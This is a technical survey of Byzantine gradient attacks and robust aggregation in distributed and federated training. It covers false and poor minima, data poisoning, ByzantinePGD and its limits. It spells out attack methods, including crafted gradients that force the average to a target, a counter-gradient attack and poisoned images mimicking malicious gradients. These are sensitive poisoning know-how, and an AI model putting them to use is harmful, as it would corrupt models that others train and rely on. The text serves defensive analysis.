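# Gradient attacks that steer training into poor or harmful minima, and robust aggregation against them

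## Training on gradients from clients that cannot be trusted

Distributed training fits one machine-learning model on many machines at once. Clients, which may be machines in a data centre, hospitals or phones, each use their own data to compute how the model should change, and a central server that holds the model combines their results. The server therefore relies on results it did not compute. In federated learning, a form of distributed training, the data stay with the clients, usually for privacy, so the server cannot recompute those results.

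In a gradient attack, a malicious client sends gradients chosen to change the model in ways its operator does not want. Researchers call such a client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may send anything, including messages coordinated with other bad components. A Byzantine client need not be malicious. Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*, also count hardware faults, software errors and network problems as Byzantine.

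### Gradient descent and the loss landscape

A model is a list $\theta$ of $d$ numbers, its parameters, and $d$ can run to billions. The training loss $F(\theta)$ measures how badly the model with those parameters does on the training data. Its gradient $\nabla F(\theta)$ is another list of $d$ numbers, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the opposite way, over and over:

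$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla F(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all the data, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch at each step. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and using a batch of $b$ examples cuts the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{b}$ compared with a single example. Because of this noise, two honest clients almost never send the same vector, so a server cannot treat disagreement as proof of malice.

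It helps to picture the loss as the height of a landscape over the space of parameters. Take a model with only two parameters and the loss

$$F(x,y) = \tfrac14 (x^2-1)^2 + \tfrac12 y^2, \qquad \nabla F(x,y) = (x^3 - x,\; y).$$

The gradient is zero at three points. The points $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ are local minima, where the loss rises in every direction. The third point, $(0,0)$, is a saddle point, where the loss rises along $y$ and falls along $x$. With small steps, gradient descent converges to $(1,0)$ from any point with $x>0$ and to $(-1,0)$ from any point with $x<0$. These two half-planes are the basins of the two minima.

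Both minima have a loss of zero, so the training loss is no basis for preferring either. The models can still behave differently in deployment, where they will meet inputs the training data didn't cover. Real networks have far more parameters, but their loss landscapes also have saddle points and multiple minima. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that many of the zero-gradient points in such landscapes are saddle points far from any local minimum.

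### One round of training

In each round of distributed SGD, the server sends the current parameters $\theta_t$ to all $n$ clients. Each honest client computes a gradient $g_i$ at $\theta_t$ on a batch drawn from its own data and sends it back. The server combines the $n$ vectors with an aggregation rule, by default the plain average, and takes one gradient descent step with the result. If a client sends nothing, the server needs a substitute for the missing vector; *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) uses a vector of zeros.

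Federated averaging asks more of each client between messages, since phones on a slow connection cannot report after every batch. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the model. Each one takes several steps of SGD on its own data and returns either its new parameters or the difference from the old ones. The server averages these, usually giving more weight to clients with more data. (If the server takes a client's word for how much data it has, a liar can raise its own weight.)

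The difference that comes back is a model update, and after more than one local step it is no longer a gradient. With one local step the update is $-\eta g$, so the two carry the same information. With two steps the second gradient comes from a point the client has already moved to, and the update is approximately

$$-\eta\,(2g - \eta H g),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the client's loss curves. Each further step adds more of the client's own curvature, evaluated at points the server never visits.

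Long local training changes where training ends, even when every client is honest. Suppose one client has the loss $\tfrac32(\theta-1)^2$ and another has $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$. The average loss is lowest at $\theta = 0.5$. But if both clients train to their own minima, they return $1$ and $-1$, and the server settles at the average, $0$. A bound on how far an attacker can shift one gradient is therefore less informative about a run that aggregates long updates. Most of the theory concerns single gradients, so an operator who runs federated averaging should check whether a quoted guarantee covers it.

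### Why a plain average fails

Suppose client $n$ is malicious, knows what the others sent, and wants the average to equal some vector $U$ of its choosing. It sends

$$g_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} g_i, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i = \frac1n\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} g_i + nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} g_i\Big) = U.$$

Blanchard and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 1 for any fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights. Adding more honest clients doesn't help, because the attacker only has to send a longer vector. Averaging a random subset of the reports doesn't help either, at least in the setting of *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017), where the attacker also sees the random bits that the server uses to choose the subset.

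The attack still works approximately when the attacker doesn't know the other clients' gradients exactly. If the attacker has only an estimate $\hat S$ of their sum $S$ and sends $nU - \hat S$, the average is $U + (S-\hat S)/n$, so the error in the estimate is divided by $n$. If the attacker can estimate the true gradient well and lacks only the honest clients' sampling noise, the average lands about as close to the target $U$ as an honest average would to the true gradient.

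A client can also infer the sum of the gradients from the server's model updates. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) describes a counter-gradient attack that needs only the last two models, the learning rates and the attacker's own previous report. The change in the model reveals the total gradient of the last round. The attacker subtracts its own report to get the sum of everyone else's, and uses that as its forecast for the next round. The attack was tested on handwritten digits with ten honest clients holding 6,000 images each, and the attacker's target was a model that labels every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2 and so on. The attack succeeded when the training objective let a client's gradient grow without limit, and failed when the objective capped the length of each client's gradient. Such caps, and other aggregation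 rules that limit one client's influence, are the usual answer to Lemma 1. They leave a smaller error that the attacker still controls, which is enough for the attacks that follow.

### Four outcomes that papers often merge

An attack can break training in different ways, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) attacked image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. With every gradient attack they ran against plain averaging, the best validation accuracy was near 10%, the level expected from guessing. The resulting models were useless, but this result doesn't show whether their parameters had stopped changing, wandered or grown without bound.

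In the two-parameter landscape above, suppose the model is at $(0.1, 0)$, just on the good side of the saddle. The honest gradient there is about $(-0.099, 0)$, so descent moves the model slowly towards $(1,0)$. If malicious clients can shift the first component of the aggregate by $+0.099$, the sum is zero and the model stops. This is a false minimum, where the loss still slopes downhill and training has stopped only because the malicious gradients cancel the honest ones.

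If the malicious clients push slightly harder for a while, the model slides past $x=0$ into the other basin. They can then stop attacking, because honest gradients will carry the model down to $(-1,0)$. If the model there behaves badly in use, that point is a poor minimum, even though it is a genuine minimum of the training loss.

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) includes a proof in which malicious clients make the model drift endlessly. Half the honest clients always send the gradient $C$ and half send $-C$, so the honest average is zero and the model should not move. The server averages the $n-f$ gradients that agree best, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients. If exactly a third of all clients are malicious, they can choose a value that makes the server discard one honest half. The parameter then moves by $1.5\,\eta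 C$ every round for as long as training runs.

Divergence is faster and easier to notice. If the attacker reverses the aggregate gradient, the server increases the loss, and $y$ in the toy landscape grows by a constant factor at each step.

| Outcome | What the model does | What the honest gradients do there | If the malicious clients leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| False minimum | Stops | Point downhill, but malicious gradients cancel them | Training resumes |
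| Poor minimum | Stops | Vanish, as at any real minimum | The model stays where it is |
| Endless drift | Keeps moving | Vary from place to place | Descends from wherever it has got to |
| Divergence | Leaves any useful region | Often grow very large | Usually needs an earlier checkpoint |

The distinction matters to someone running a defence because, as the last column shows, removing the attacker fixes a false minimum but not a poor one. Divergence is visible on any loss curve, and steady drift is usually visible in the size of the parameters. False and poor minima both look like a converged run, and the discussion from here on is about them.

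### What a defender has to state about the attacker

A claim that a run "tolerates malicious clients" means little unless it specifies what those clients can do and how many there are in each round. Let $f$ be the number of malicious clients among the $n$ that report in a round. No general guarantee is possible once $f \ge n/2$, because the server can't tell which half is honest. In federated learning, the server samples clients, so even a small malicious share of the population can sometimes make up half or more of a round. Suppose 5% of a very large population is malicious and the server samples ten clients a round. The chance that five or more of the ten are malicious is about 6 in 100,000 in any one round, but the chance that this happens at least once in 10,000 rounds is about 47%. Most aggregation rules also need $f$ as an input. Chen and colleagues assume that the server knows it from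 past failure statistics, which is reasonable for broken machines but much less so for an adversary who has not appeared before.

Threat models also differ in what the attacker knows. Blanchard and colleagues let malicious clients see every honest vector before they choose their own. In Chen and colleagues' model, they also know all the training data and the server's random bits. Yin and colleagues grant complete knowledge of the algorithm and of the data on every machine, but assume the attacker cannot predict the server's random numbers, because their defence depends on random perturbation. The attacker in Bouaziz and colleagues is weaker. It knows the current parameters and the aggregation rule but cannot see the honest batch, so it makes its estimates from a separate dataset drawn from the same distribution. Every client in an ordinary federated run receives the parameters, so a defender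 should assume the attacker knows at least those. Collusion also makes attackers stronger. Blanchard and colleagues show that a server which picks the report with the smallest total squared distance to all the others can withstand one malicious client but not two, because one can shift the centre of the reports while the other submits a report at the shifted centre.

How long clients stay malicious is the detail that threat models most easily leave vague. Malicious clients must keep cancelling the honest gradients to hold the model at a false minimum, but they can push it into a poor minimum by acting only until it changes basins, which might take just a short stretch early in training. Chen and colleagues allow a different set of machines to turn malicious in each round, which undermines any defence that relies on a client's track record.

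Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall quality, while a targeted attack produces a chosen behaviour and leaves the rest intact, so accuracy on a clean test set will not reveal it. Bouaziz and colleagues also count delay as a goal, because large training runs are expensive. A false minimum is mostly useful for untargeted attacks or delay. A poor minimum can serve any of the three goals, but only under two demanding conditions: the loss landscape must contain a minimum with the right defect, and the attacker must be able to find it.

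### Attackers who control only their data

Attackers also differ in whether they write the gradient itself (model poisoning) or only the examples that an honest program turns into a gradient (data poisoning). Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, and it seems much weaker. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable numbers and a label, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network, so most vectors in gradient space are not the gradient of any image. Some researchers have argued that defenders should worry mainly about data poisoning, because trusted machines are very unlikely to send arbitrary gradients.

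Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that gradient attacks and data poisoning are equally harmful under certain conditions. Their setting is personalised federated learning, where each user $i$ keeps a local model $\theta_i$ and a penalty ties it to a shared model $\rho$. Each user reports the gradient of that penalty. They showed that a gradient attack can bring $\rho$ to a target if and only if poisoned datasets can bring it arbitrarily close to that target. The theorem assumes convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), a constant learning rate, one of three standard penalties based on the distance between $\theta_i$ and $\rho$, and an attack whose gradients converge to a limit. It also requires local PAC\* learning, which means that any user who supplies enough honest data ends up with the local model they wanted, whatever the others send. Linear and logistic regression satisfy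 this last condition.

The proof uses an intermediate attack in which the attacker reports as though it held one fixed local model throughout. The attacker looks for a model whose penalty produces almost the same gradient as the limit to which the malicious gradients converge. It then labels a large dataset with that model's answers. By local PAC\* learning, an honest program trained on the dataset will recover the model and therefore send the required gradient. In linear regression one data point is enough, but its input must grow with the number of users and its label with the square of that number, so an outlier check could catch it. On handwritten digits, 2,000 crafted examples were effective against 60,000 honest ones.

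The resting point in this theorem is a false minimum in the sense used above, because the honest gradients do not vanish there and the attacker's limit gradient exactly offsets them. Poisoned data alone can therefore hold training at a false minimum, at least in the convex case. The theorem does not address poor minima, since a convex loss has no separate, worse minimum to steer training into. It also does not cover deep networks in general, because swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its behaviour, so there is no unique model for the data to recover. The paper makes an exception for networks in which every layer but the last is frozen, provided the attacker can produce inputs with any internal representation.

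Bouaziz and colleagues tested this experimentally on full networks. Their attacker computes a malicious gradient, then searches for images whose gradient comes as close to it as possible, clipping pixels to legal values. The search borrows from gradient inversion, a technique for reconstructing private training images from the gradients they produced. But a malicious gradient was not produced by an image, so there may be no image that matches it. With plain averaging and SGD, poisoned images making up 1% of each batch caused three of four runs to diverge. The images that succeeded imitated the gradient from an attack called Little is Enough, which shifts the gradient by a modest multiple of the spread among honest gradients. Images that imitated a reversed or perpendicular gradient did little more than slow training.

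This result has three limits. The attacker sees the current parameters and crafts new poison at every step, whereas someone who plants images in a dataset does so once. The attack's success also depended on plain SGD. Under Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step and that most large models use in some form, 20% poison only slowed training and lowered the best validation accuracy from 67% to between 61% and 63%, which took 17 to 34 epochs to reach, compared with 4 for a clean run. Direct gradient attacks under the same optimiser reduced accuracy to chance with 1%. Finally, the result shows that poison can make training diverge, which does not settle whether data alone can lead a deep network into a chosen poor minimum.

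*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for one large class of problems, defending against arbitrary gradients is not excessive even when attackers control only data. If $f$ of the $n$ clients corrupt their data, no standard gradient-based algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of $\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$, where $\zeta$ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ and $\mu$ how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. A method built to withstand arbitrary gradients reaches that same order. The class consists of smooth losses for which $\|\nabla F\|^2 \ge 2\mu(F - F^*)$, where $F^*$ is the lowest attainable loss. Under this inequality, the loss is at its lowest wherever the gradient is zero, so saddle points and local minima with a higher loss are ruled out by assumption.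 Many different models may still share that lowest loss, and the bound does not protect against ending at one that behaves badly in use. The result is therefore at best suggestive for the loss landscapes considered here.

It also covers only the training loss. On unseen data, the two kinds of attacker can do different amounts of harm, even for convex losses. Boudou and colleagues studied how much changing one honest training example can change the final model's loss on any input. This quantity limits the gap between training and test performance. Data poisoning worsens it in proportion to $f/(n-f)$, while arbitrary gradients worsen it at least in proportion to $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ once a third or more of the clients are malicious. With 50 malicious clients out of 101, these expressions are about 1 and 7, ignoring constant factors. Arbitrary gradients can do more harm because a client that writes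 its own gradients can watch the honest ones and change tactics in response, whereas a poisoner must choose its dataset before training starts. The analysis gives no strong lower bound when fewer than a third of the clients are malicious, so it is unknown whether the difference between the attacks persists there.

Defending against a stronger attacker than the real one can make training less accurate. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies clients that can mislabel examples but otherwise follow the protocol, such as users of a secure email system who mark spam as legitimate. This limit on the attack bounds the damage to each gradient. When honest clients' data differ enough, the plain average has a smaller worst-case error than the leading robust rules, which tend to discard unusual honest clients along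 with the bad ones. Whether a defender can rely on this result depends on who runs the code. If users upload examples and the operator computes the gradients, a data-only attacker is the right model. If the training program runs on a device that the client controls, the client can replace the program, and the two lines of algebra above apply to the plain average again.

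## How a bounded gradient error creates a false minimum

Yin and colleagues worked out how much harm malicious clients can do in a non-convex landscape with the error that a robust aggregation rule leaves them, whichever rule it is. They call a rule a $\Delta$-inexact gradient oracle if its output $\hat g(\theta)$ satisfies

$$\|\hat g(\theta) - \nabla F(\theta)\| \le \Delta$$

at every $\theta$ the run could visit. ("Oracle" is optimisation jargon for whatever supplies the gradient when the algorithm asks for one.) The malicious clients can place the aggregate anywhere in this ball of radius $\Delta$. Real attackers usually can't reach the whole ball, so the model is pessimistic, but a defence that survives it doesn't rely on guessing which attack will come. The bound has to hold everywhere because malicious clients influence where the run goes, and they would steer towards any region where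 it failed.

In this analysis $F$ is the loss averaged over the whole data distribution, not just over the clients' examples. So $\Delta$ includes sampling error from honest clients and is above zero even when nobody attacks. Its size also depends on the aggregation rule, but the argument below depends only on the value of $\Delta$.

### Where descent can stall

Suppose $F$ is $L$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Then any step from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ satisfies

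$$F(\theta') \le F(\theta) + \langle \nabla F(\theta),\, \theta'-\theta\rangle + \tfrac{L}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2 .$$

Write $g$ for the true gradient and $e$ for the error, so that the server steps along $g+e$. With learning rate $1/L$, the step is $\theta'-\theta = -(g+e)/L$, and substituting it gives

$$F(\theta') \le F(\theta) - \tfrac1L\langle g,\, g+e\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2L}\|g+e\|^2 = F(\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2L}\|g\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2L}\|e\|^2 .$$

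The terms that mix $g$ and $e$ cancel. Since $\|e\|\le\Delta$,

$$F(\theta') \le F(\theta) - \frac{\|\nabla F(\theta)\|^2}{2L} + \frac{\Delta^2}{2L}.$$

If the true gradient $g$ is longer than $\Delta$, the loss falls whatever the malicious clients do. Otherwise, the inequality doesn't guarantee a decrease, and the malicious clients can prevent one by choosing $e=-g$, which makes the aggregate zero and stops the model. Every point where the gradient's length is at most $\Delta$ is therefore a potential false minimum.

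The server sees only $\hat g$, which still allows a weaker test. If $\|\hat g\|$ exceeds $3\Delta$, the norm of the true gradient exceeds $2\Delta$ and the step lowers the loss by at least $3\Delta^2/2L$. The loss can't fall below its minimum $F^*$, so from a starting loss $F_0$ the server can take at most $2L(F_0-F^*)/3\Delta^2$ such steps before the norm of the aggregate drops to $3\Delta$ or less. Robust descent therefore always reaches a region where the gradient is small, but the value of this guarantee depends on how high the loss can be there.

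### A crest with a loss of 0.25

Yin and colleagues' first example is $F(\theta) = (\theta^2-1)^2/4$, the earlier two-parameter landscape restricted to the line $y=0$. The saddle becomes a local maximum at $\theta=0$, where the loss is 0.25, between the minima at $-1$ and $1$. The gradient is $\theta^3-\theta$.

When $\Delta=0.1$, the malicious clients can set the aggregate to exactly zero for any $\theta$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, because the true gradient there is no larger than 0.1 in magnitude. Training then stops at a loss between 0.245 and 0.25. A run that starts from a uniformly random point between $-1$ and $1$ has a 10% chance of starting in this region.

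The same attack does much less damage near a real minimum. Around $\theta=1$, the malicious clients can hold the model anywhere between about 0.946 and 1.047, and the worst loss in that interval is about 0.003, nearly ninety times lower than at the crest.

With a convex loss, a bounded gradient error can do only this milder kind of harm. Yin and colleagues compare the double well with $F(\theta)=(\theta-1)^2$, whose gradient is $2(\theta-1)$. From any starting point, an error of 0.1 can hold the model at most 0.05 away from the minimum, at a loss of 0.0025. Reducing $\Delta$ tenfold divides that loss by 100. In the double well, the same reduction makes the stuck region ten times narrower, but a run that starts inside it still stops at a loss of about 0.25. We can therefore learn little about false minima in neural networks from guarantees that assume a convex loss or the inequality that Farhadkhani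 and colleagues assumed in 2024, because both assumptions rule out a crest like this one.

### Holding a model at a saddle

In one dimension, descent moves away from the crest, so the attacker depends on an unlucky start. With more parameters, ordinary descent can carry the model towards a saddle, because the loss falls towards the saddle along some directions before it falls away along others. Yin and colleagues' second example covers this case. With the axes named as in the earlier landscape, the loss near the origin is

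$$F(x,y) = -\tfrac{\lambda}{2}x^2 + \tfrac12 y^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad \nabla F = (-\lambda x,\; y),$$

where $\lambda>0$ measures how sharply the loss bends downwards along $x$. (The earlier landscape has $\lambda=1$ at its saddle.) Honest gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1+\eta\lambda$ at every step, so the model leaves unless $x$ is exactly zero at the start, which has probability zero for a random start.

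Suppose the malicious clients erase the first component of the aggregate, so that the server receives $(0,y)$. This requires an error of $\lambda|x|$, which is within their budget whenever $|x|\le\Delta/\lambda$. The server then descends $\tfrac12y^2$, which is flat in $x$. The honest gradients bring $y$ to zero while $x$ never changes, so the model stops at $(x,0)$, which is not even the saddle when $x\neq0$.

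The stuck region is a band of half-width $\Delta/\lambda$ on either side of the line $x=0$. A defender might try to leave it by moving the model to a random point in a disc of radius $r$ around the saddle. The chance that the malicious clients can still hold it is the share of the disc's area that lies in the band:

$$P = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arcsin s + s\sqrt{1-s^2}\right), \qquad s=\frac{\Delta}{\lambda r}.$$

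For $s=0.1$ this is about 13%, and for $s=0.5$ about 61%. For $s\ge1$ the band covers the whole disc, so the model can't leave. Drawing the random point from the edge of the disc rather than its interior reduces the first two figures to 6% and 33%. A larger $r$ helps more, but it loses more progress if the starting point was a good minimum. Also, the quadratic formula no longer describes the loss far from the saddle.

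Defence is harder for real models because they have so many parameters. In a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions, a random point typically lies only about $r/\sqrt d$ from the centre along any one direction. With a million parameters and $s=0.001$, the point has about a 68% chance of landing in the band, compared with 0.13% in two dimensions. These figures assume a single downhill direction. If the saddle has many, the attacker must cancel the slope along all of them with the same error budget, and is less able to keep training near the saddle.

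Malicious clients also don't have to be present in every round. Suppose they leave when the model is halfway to the edge of the band and $\eta\lambda=0.01$. The honest gradients then take about 70 rounds to move it to the edge. If the malicious clients return before then, they can use the unused part of their budget to push it back towards the middle. Sampling different clients each round may therefore not be enough to get the model out of the band.

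Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) remark in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the ordinary noise of SGD is usually enough to escape saddle points in practice. Under attack, the noise must also overcome the push back towards the middle. Suppose the honest part of the aggregate has noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ along $x$, and let $\Delta$ be the malicious part of the error alone. Treating the noise as diffusion against that push gives an escape time that grows roughly like $\exp(\Delta^2/\lambda\eta\sigma^2)$. With $\Delta=0.1$, $\lambda=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the exponent is 1 if $\sigma=1$, and the model leaves quickly. If $\sigma=0.1$, the exponent is 100, and the model effectively never leaves. This is a rough estimate for an idealised saddle, but it suggests that large batches and small learning rates make a false minimum easier to maintain because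 they reduce the noise in training.

### ByzantinePGD

Yin and colleagues' defence, Byzantine Perturbed Gradient Descent or ByzantinePGD, uses random moves that are large enough to overcome an error of $\Delta$. It works with any aggregation rule that has a known $\Delta$:

1. Run gradient descent with learning rate $1/L$ on the robust aggregate until the aggregate's length is at most $3\Delta$. Call this point $\tilde\theta$.
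2. Move the model to a random point in the ball of radius $r$ around $\tilde\theta$.
3. Run up to $T$ more steps of robust descent. If the model gets a distance $R$ away from the random point, conclude that $\tilde\theta$ was a saddle and go back to step 1 from the current position.
4. Otherwise, return to $\tilde\theta$ and repeat steps 2 and 3 with a fresh random point. After $Q$ failures, stop and output $\tilde\theta$.

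The threshold in step 1 comes from the descent inequality. If the norm of the estimated gradient is above $3\Delta$, progress is certain. Otherwise, the norm of the true gradient is at most $4\Delta$. Some earlier algorithms for escaping saddles detected an escape by a drop in the loss, but here the server would have to get the loss from clients, some of which report false values. The server can measure how far the model has moved without any information from clients.

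The proof that step 3 works compares two hypothetical runs that start from different points in the ball, separated by a gap $h$ along the saddle's steepest downhill direction. If the loss has curvature $-\gamma$ in that direction, a gradient step widens the gap by about $\gamma h/L$, while malicious clients can narrow it by at most $2\Delta/L$. If $h$ is large enough, the widening exceeds the narrowing and the gap grows exponentially, provided the curvature doesn't change much over the region (which requires an assumption on how fast the Hessian varies). After $T$ steps the runs would be at least $2(R+r)$ apart. Two runs that had both stayed within $R$ of their starting points would be closer together than that, so at least one must have escaped.

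It follows that the stuck region is thinner than $h$ along the downhill direction. A random point in the ball lands in it with probability at most $2h\sqrt d/r$, where the $\sqrt d$ reflects the effect of high dimension described above. Yin and colleagues set

$$r = \frac{4\,\Delta^{3/5}d^{3/10}}{\sqrt{\rho}}, \qquad R=\frac{\Delta^{2/5}d^{1/5}}{\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\rho$ bounds how fast the Hessian changes from place to place. With their choice of $h$, the chance of failure in one round is then at most a half, so ten rounds all fail with probability below one in a thousand. The malicious clients must not be able to predict the random draws, or they could arrange for $\tilde\theta$ to lie where the next draw falls into the stuck region.

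Malicious clients can fake an escape at a genuine minimum only a limited number of times. They could do so by dragging the model a distance $R$ within $T$ steps, but Yin and colleagues show that any such move lowers the loss by at least a fixed amount, and the loss can only fall so far. Their proof doesn't use the downward curvature, so it applies to fake escapes too.

### The guarantee and its limit

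With probability at least $1-\delta$, ByzantinePGD outputs a point where

$$\|\nabla F(\tilde\theta)\| \le 4\Delta, \qquad \lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2F(\tilde\theta)\big) \ge -1900\,(\sqrt\rho+L)\,\Delta^{2/5}d^{1/5}\log\frac{10}{\Delta}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the curvature along the direction that bends downwards most. A point with a small gradient and no strongly negative curvature is an approximate second-order stationary point. A bound on the gradient alone is a first-order guarantee, which the crest of the double well would satisfy. The second-order guarantee excludes sharp saddles, but it still allows very flat saddles and any real minimum, even if its model behaves badly in use.

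The number of rounds grows as $1/\Delta^2$, up to logarithmic factors, which is about the best rate gradient descent can achieve without an attacker. The curvature bound tightens more slowly than $\Delta$ shrinks. Making $\Delta$ ten times smaller tightens the bound by a factor of about 2.5, ignoring the logarithm.

No algorithm that learns about the loss only through such an oracle could do much better. Yin and colleagues prove this with a family of gently rippling losses,

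$$F_s(\theta) = \Delta^{3/2}\sin\!\big(\Delta^{-1/2}\theta + s\big).$$

The slope never exceeds $\Delta$, so the oracle can return zero everywhere, which gives the algorithm no information about the shift $s$. For any point the algorithm outputs, there is some $s$ for which the function has gradient $\Delta/\sqrt2$ and curvature $-\sqrt{\Delta/2}$ at that point. For $\Delta=0.1$, that curvature is about $-0.22$. Defences of this type therefore cannot avoid some false minima at shallow saddles without a smaller $\Delta$ or more information. This limit is of order $\Delta^{1/2}$, while ByzantinePGD achieves order $\Delta^{2/5}$, and Yin and colleagues left open which of the two can be improved.

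SafeguardSGD, by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, uses more information because it tracks each client's gradients over many rounds. If it runs long enough, it can reach any chosen gradient accuracy $\varepsilon$ with curvature no lower than $-\sqrt\varepsilon$.

The size of the model matters as much as $\Delta$. Smoothness alone implies that the curvature is at least $-L$, so a weaker bound is uninformative. Yin and colleagues' proof shows that theirs is always uninformative once $\Delta>1/\sqrt d$, a threshold of 0.001 for a million parameters and about 0.00003 for a billion. For aggregation rules that treat each coordinate separately, the known bounds on $\Delta$ also grow with $d$, which makes it even harder to guarantee that $\Delta$ stays below this threshold.

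The constants are a worse problem, because with $L=\rho=1$ and just two parameters, the published formula is informative only if $\Delta$ is below about $10^{-13}$. Yin and colleagues say they made no attempt to optimise the constants, so it would be unfair to judge the method's real performance by this threshold. But because of these constants, an operator can't take settings for $r$, $R$, $T$ and $Q$ from the theorem, which shows how the design behaves as $\Delta$ becomes very small.

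### Large neural networks

The theorem requires constants $L$ and $\rho$ that hold throughout the region training could reach, and it isn't clear that large networks have usable ones. Even a toy network can have no constants that hold over its whole parameter space. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and then $b$, and is trained to map 1 to 1 has the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. The second derivative of this loss with respect to $a$ is $b^2$, which grows without limit as $b$ grows, so no single $L$ works for all weights.

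Yin and colleagues show that the run stays inside a ball around its starting point, so the constants $L$ and $\rho$ need to hold only in that ball. However, the ball's radius is proportional to $(F_0-F^*)/\Delta$, with a factor that depends on $L$ and $\rho$. Many networks also use units with a kink, such as the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The gradient can jump at a kink, although averaging over a continuous distribution of data may smooth out the jumps.

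The attack works without any of these assumptions. The two-weight network has a saddle at the origin, where both weights are zero. Near the saddle, the gradient's length nearly equals the distance from it, so with $\Delta=0.1$ malicious clients can freeze any run that starts within about 0.1 of the origin. The loss there is about 0.5, while the minimum is 0. If a large network fails the smoothness conditions, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, and the network is no safer from false minima.

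The theorem also assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution and compute each gradient on all the data they hold. Allen-Zhu and colleagues consider such full-batch gradients less practical than SGD for deep learning. Clients must compute gradients at the server's current parameters, so the theorem does not cover federated averaging with several local steps. The server also needs the value of $\Delta$, which requires a sound limit on the number of malicious clients. If the real error is larger than assumed, the random moves may be too small to leave the stuck region, and the server will then stop at a false minimum and report it as a real one.

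Yin and colleagues published no experiments, but Ghosh, Maity and colleagues (2021) ran ByzantinePGD as a baseline for their own method in *Escaping Saddle Points in Distributed Newton's Method*. They split two standard classification datasets among 20 clients and fitted models with 123 and 300 parameters. Their method needed at least 48%, 29% and 25% fewer iterations than ByzantinePGD when 10%, 15% and 20% of the clients were malicious, respectively.

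This comparison measures speed and provides very little evidence about false minima. The malicious clients added random noise, trained on random or flipped labels, or reversed their updates, but none tried to hold the model at a saddle. The runs also stopped when the gradient became small, a criterion that a false minimum can satisfy. None of the models was a neural network.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues did train a neural network, the image classifier ResNet-20, and their baselines included the coordinate-wise median, one of the rules that ByzantinePGD can use. But they don't mention the random moves or the escape test, so they appear to have tested the aggregation rule without the part that deals with saddle points. ByzantinePGD is well argued, but on this evidence its main claim remains untested at the scale where people would want to use it.

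### Later guarantees

Ghosh and colleagues used curvature information instead of random moves to escape saddle points. Each client computes its own gradient and Hessian, then solves a small optimisation problem based on the classical cubic-regularised Newton method. The solution is an update that points away from saddles. The server discards the longest updates and averages the rest. Their theorem guarantees that some point along the run has a small gradient and no strongly negative curvature. Both bounds have limits set by how far any honest client's gradient and Hessian can differ from the true ones.

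Their theorem allows any malicious share up to a half, which can't be right as stated. Suppose eight of 20 clients are malicious, the 12 honest clients all send the same update $u$, and the server discards the nine longest updates. The malicious clients send $-0.99u$. These updates are slightly shorter than the honest ones, so the server discards nine honest updates and averages the remaining three with the eight malicious ones. The result is about $-0.45u$, which increases the loss. At a malicious share of 20%, the highest tested in the experiments, the same attack leaves ten honest updates against four, and the average still reduces the loss. The defence is therefore unreliable near the stated limit.

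*Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (2024) gives a framework for finding second-order stationary points when a fraction of the functions being averaged is corrupt, and applies it to recovering a low-rank matrix from measurements. This problem belongs to a class in which every second-order stationary point is a global minimum, while first-order ones may be bad solutions, so the second-order guarantee is much more useful. Nobody has shown that large networks have this property in general, and for them the same guarantee would only exclude saddle points.

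A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no new second-order guarantee against malicious clients, though one may exist. The closest result is in *Negative Curvature Methods with High-Probability Complexity Guarantees for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2026), whose method reaches second-order stationary points by using noisy Hessian estimates to look for downhill directions. The errors it handles follow probabilistic bounds, whereas malicious clients choose their errors. Yin and colleagues had earlier considered such a search but said it was unclear whether it could be made robust.

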